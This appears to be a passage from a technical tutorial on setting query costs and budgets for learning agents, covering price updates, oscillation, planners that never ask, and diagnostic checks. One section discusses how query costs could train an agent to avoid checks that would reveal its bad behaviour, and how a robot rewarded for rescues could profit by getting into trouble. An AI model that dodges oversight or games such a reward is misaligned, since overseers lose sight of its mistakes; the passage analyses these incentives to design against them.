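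If the requests come independently from one distribution and η is of order 1/√T, the method's total reward falls short of the best allocation in hindsight by order √T. This result assumes that the decision-maker knows the value of each use of the resource before choosing, as an airline knows the fare. An agent can only estimate the value of an answer before asking, so the reward guarantee doesn't carry over directly to queries. The limit on early spending still applies, provided the agent stops asking when the price rises above some level.

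Bandits with knapsacks are a related family of problems in which actions use up limited resources. For example, a shop with a fixed stock experiments with prices to find the most profitable one. *Bandits with Knapsacks* gives a primal-dual algorithm, and *Adversarial Bandits with Knapsacks* (Immorlica, Sankararaman and colleagues, 2018) extends the model to conditions that change arbitrarily. In both, the interaction ends when a resource runs out, so the shop loses all its later sales. An agent with no queries left, however, keeps acting and earning reward, and loses only the improvements that later answers would have brought.

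This difference matters in a plain bandit, where the agent loses nothing by making all its queries first. If it has 50 queries for 1,000 rounds and asks in each of the first 50, the observed rate is 1. With η = 10, the first update would raise the price by 9.5, just when the answers are most useful. For a plain bandit, the designer should adjust the price between runs by comparing each run's total queries with B. Adjusting it during a run suits tasks in which new kinds of cases keep arriving.

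With enough recorded data, the designer can search for the price before the run. Min, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, do this for language-model agents that can call on a stronger model for help. An agent earns 1 for completing a task and loses r for each request. For each value of r, they use the recorded data to calculate the best policy and its expected number of requests, and they change r until that number meets the budget. Each calculation takes minutes and needs no new calls to the stronger model. On simulated household tasks, the resulting agents made roughly one request per task and performed about as well as a system that used help at every step, about eight times per task. The method depends on the recorded data resembling the tasks the agent will face.

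### Slow adjustment and oscillation

Suppose the agent's query rate is 0.15 − 0.05λ, so the right price for a target of 0.05 is λ = 2. The designer starts at λ = 1 and updates the price after every 100 rounds. With η = 1, each update closes only a twentieth of the remaining gap to λ = 2. The agent gets almost 100 queries ahead of the plan, and the 500 queries run out soon after round 8,000. With η = 10, the agent gets about ten queries ahead, and the budget lasts until about round 9,800.

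A large step causes a different problem if the agent takes time to react. Suppose η = 20 and the query rate in each block depends on the price in the previous block.

| Block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Query rate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The cycle then repeats indefinitely. The agent makes no queries in a third of the blocks, but a designer who checks only the total would miss this because the average rate is exactly 0.05. With η = 10, the price peaks at 2.25 and then settles. If the designer instead keeps η = 20 but waits for the agent to adapt before measuring its rate, the price reaches 2 in one step.

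Stooke and colleagues saw either oscillation or overshoot followed by slow settling in most of their simulated robot tasks. The basic update adds up past excesses, so the price is still high when the agent gets back to its limit. Unlike in the example above, larger steps reduced the oscillation in their tests, but the price swung between extremes and the robots earned less reward. Adding a term proportional to the current excess damped the oscillation while keeping rewards high. Another term, which reacts when the excess is growing, helped prevent overshoot. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) also finds that a proportional term reduces oscillation and overshoot in constrained optimisation more generally.

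The running total of past excesses can grow very quickly when the limit is tight and the agent starts far above it. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) therefore replaces the total with a weighted average. This keeps the price from rising too fast, but with a query budget, the average excess and the price both decay to zero once the agent reaches its target rate. The price can stay positive only if the agent keeps querying slightly above that rate, so the hard stop will eventually cut the agent off.

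### When the need for labels rises late

The update depends only on what has already happened, so it can't save queries for unexpected needs. In an example adapted from Immorlica and colleagues, an agent has 50 queries for 100 days. Each answer in the first 50 days adds 0.5 to its reward. In the last 50 days, either every answer adds 1 or every answer adds 0, and the agent can't tell which in advance.

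If the later answers are worth 1, the best fixed rate is to ask on half of all days, which earns 37.5. If they are worth nothing, the best fixed rate is to ask on each of the first 50 days, which earns 25. An agent that uses 40 queries early earns 30 in the first case and 20 in the second, so the best fixed rate earns 1.25 times as much in both. No other split of the queries has a lower worst-case ratio. A steady target of one query every two days earns 37.5 in the first case but 12.5, half of the best, in the second.

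A designer who does expect a change can build it into the target. *Robust Budget Pacing with a Single Sample* (2023) describes a version of the update that accepts a different spending target for each round. If a moderation service will open to a new country for the last quarter of 10,000 rounds, the target could be 0.02 queries per round before the opening and 0.14 after it, which still adds up to 500 queries.

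### When the agent never asks

An agent may make no queries even when the price is not too high, as Schulze and Evans's test of two planners shows. The task was a bandit with two options that succeeded 20 and 80 per cent of the time, and each query cost 0.5. Over 30 rounds, always choosing the better option would earn 24 on average, and choosing at random would earn 15.

At this price, asking is worthwhile. Under the beliefs Schulze and Evans gave the planners, each option starts with an expected success rate of 0.5, and one answer moves that option's rate to 0.75 or 0.25. After a failure, the agent can switch to the other option, so one answer raises its expected reward per round from 0.5 to 0.625. Over the 29 remaining rounds, the gain totals about 3.6, seven times the price.

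An optimal agent would therefore start querying at once. Yet the first planner, BAMCP, almost never queried in runs of 30 rounds, and did so only with low probability in runs of 50. BAMCP evaluates each choice by simulating many possible futures. It plans the early rounds of each simulation carefully, then finishes with a quick rule that has learned only from real answers. Even if an option succeeds ten times out of ten in a simulation, the quick rule is still as likely to pick the other one. The simulated agent doesn't use the information it gets from a query, so the query appears to have a cost of 0.5 and no benefit. The planner then makes no real queries, so the quick rule never improves.

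BAMCP++ lets the quick rule learn from the simulated answers as well, and averages several simulations before deciding which choices to examine further, so one unlucky result is less likely to rule out a query. In runs of more than 15 rounds, its score came close to that of an agent that always picks the better option, minus the cost of up to three queries. Schulze and Evans used this comparison because the true optimum is hard to calculate. BAMCP++ still did poorly in runs of about 12 rounds, although asking was worthwhile there too. In a short run, a query is worthwhile only if the agent makes almost no mistakes afterwards, and most simulated futures include some mistakes.

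This failure can also occur without query costs. Schulze and Evans tested BAMCP on an ordinary task with free rewards, in which the agent had to complete a long loop to discover whether it was worth repeating. As the loop got longer, BAMCP ended up no better than a simple learning algorithm.

Simple value learning is even less suited to the problem. An algorithm such as Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the total reward that follows each action in each state. Here it needs two estimates per action, one with a query and one without. A query costs c but doesn't change the task reward or the next state, so the algorithm learns that asking is worse by c, however small c is. The answer improves later choices, but the algorithm credits the benefit to those choices rather than to the query. To avoid this, the designer can include the agent's beliefs in the state or use a separate rule for queries.

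A direct test is to force some queries and compare the scores with and without them, after subtracting query costs. In the bandit above, suppose the agent must ask about each option once and then stay with whichever did better, choosing at random if they tie. It picks the better option 80 per cent of the time and scores about 19, compared with 15 for choosing at random. If forced queries raise the score, the agent is undervaluing answers and the fault is in its algorithm. If they lower the score at every quantity the designer tries, the agent may be right not to ask.

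The online update keeps lowering the price λ while the agent makes no queries. If λ is almost zero and the agent still makes none, a high price can't be the reason.

### When the agent asks at the wrong times

A plain bandit agent should make its queries early, so running out of budget early can be fine. It is a problem if unfamiliar cases are still arriving. The price may have started too low or risen too slowly, or the agent may be overestimating the value of answers. To test whether the agent queried too much early on, the designer can buy some answers after the budget runs out and check whether they improve the agent's choices more than its last regular queries did. If they do, the agent should have saved some queries, and the designer should raise the starting price or set a lower target for the early rounds.

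An agent can also use its whole budget on answers that change nothing. This can happen if it queries states it can't avoid, as in Late Fork, or if it asks whenever a case looks difficult. Min and colleagues tested the second approach with requests for help. The help briefly made the task easier, but the weaker model then took over and soon got into difficulty again. In one task they illustrate, the agent succeeded when it asked for help at random moments but ended up stuck when it followed the difficulty rule.

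To check for wasted answers, the designer can delete some from the agent's records, recalculate its policy and see whether any choice changes. Deleting answers in groups is better, because removing a single answer often changes nothing even when the group is valuable. If removing half the answers about a state never changes the policy, the agent probably asks about that state too often.

The opposite problem is an agent that stops asking before conditions change. Stopping for good is right in a bandit with fixed average rewards, but if the rewards can change, an agent that has stopped can't detect a fall. The designer should set aside some evaluations for random times and restart the queries if the results get worse. For example, if a moderation system's true accuracy is 70 per cent, an estimate from 40 random checks has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which is small enough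 to detect a fall from 90 per cent.

### Does charging for queries teach an agent to avoid supervision?

A query cost is meant to reduce supervision somewhat. In *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization*, Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020) subtract the cost of measuring the environment's state from an agent's reward. During training, the agent gradually replaces these measurements with its own estimates. An agent trained this way may also learn to avoid checks that would reveal bad behaviour.

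A careless implementation could create that incentive by recording every unseen reward as zero during training. An agent that has done something worth −1 then receives −1 − c if it asks and 0 if it doesn't, so the worse its behaviour, the more training discourages it from asking. The cost model counts unseen rewards in full, so a training program should replace a missing reward with an estimate, not zero. This removes the incentive only if the estimate is reasonably accurate for bad behaviour.

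One reply to the concern is to keep the cost as a separate signal. Stooke and colleagues estimate future reward and future cost separately, which helps when λ changes quickly, but they still train the policy on a combination of the two, so it has the same incentive to reduce costs as before. To remove that incentive from the component that chooses actions, the designer has to train it on task reward alone and let another component decide when to ask.

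Singi, He and colleagues tested such a design in *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Their agent learned to navigate grids using only the task reward, then asked an expert for the next move whenever its estimate of future reward was too uncertain. They compared it with an agent that was penalised for each call during training and could practise with thousands of calls. For a given number of calls, the agent trained without the penalty did as well or better. Leaving the penalty out of training therefore didn't reduce performance in these small tasks, but the expert supplied moves instead of reward labels.

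*Ask on Demand* (2026) also uses a separate component, for AI agents that work in parallel and can ask each other for help. A small language model approves or refuses each request. It learns to approve requests that raise the team's reward, and cost matters only when a request leaves the reward unchanged. This prevents a high cost from blocking useful help, but the model will approve a request that brings a tiny improvement, however high the cost, so a team with scarce experts would still need a budget.

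Other designers reward good requests. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests whether agents ask for information that their task is missing. In training, an agent's final reward is based on the share of missing items it uncovers. An agent that uncovers none gets no final reward, which is meant to discourage it from never asking. Agents trained this way asked better questions on new tasks.

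The reward for requesting help can be too large, however. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), a robot earns 1 when it explores new ground, but at least 6 when it calls for help and a person's intervention leads to progress. With these rewards, the robot could earn more by getting into trouble and being rescued than by managing alone.

These experiments show that charging an agent for observations reduces how many it makes, and that designers can separate the decision to ask from the task. None of them tests whether an agent trained with query costs goes on to hide mistakes or avoid oversight elsewhere, though this is plausible when the agent controls all of its own supervision. Random evaluations that the agent can neither predict nor refuse would weaken the incentive to avoid oversight, because the agent could no longer escape every check by asking less.

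### Checks before relying on the result

The most useful check is a sweep over c, in which the designer runs the agent at prices from far below the estimate to far above it. Let N₁ and N₂ be the expected numbers of queries under the best policies at a lower price c₁ and a higher price c₂. Each policy must score at least as well as the other at its own price, and adding those two conditions gives

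$$(c_2 - c_1)(N_1 - N_2) \ge 0.$$

The best policy therefore never asks more often when the price rises. If the agent asks more often at a higher price, by more than chance would explain, there is a fault in its algorithm. If it never asks even at the lowest prices, the designer should try the forced queries. A sudden drop in queries can be genuine, as with the support team's jump from five labels to none, so the designer should test more prices around it.

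The designer should then plot task reward, excluding query costs, against the number of queries at each price. The same graph should include results for a simple method that asks about each action a fixed number of times and then stops. If the simple method earns more reward with the same number of queries, the agent is choosing its queries badly, and changing the price c won't fix that.

If the price adjusts during the run, a plot of λ and the query rate over time will show oscillation that the total hides. To test whether the agent starts asking again after the rewards change, the designer can simulate a run in which they change halfway through. The designer should estimate performance from the random evaluations, not from the agent's own queries.
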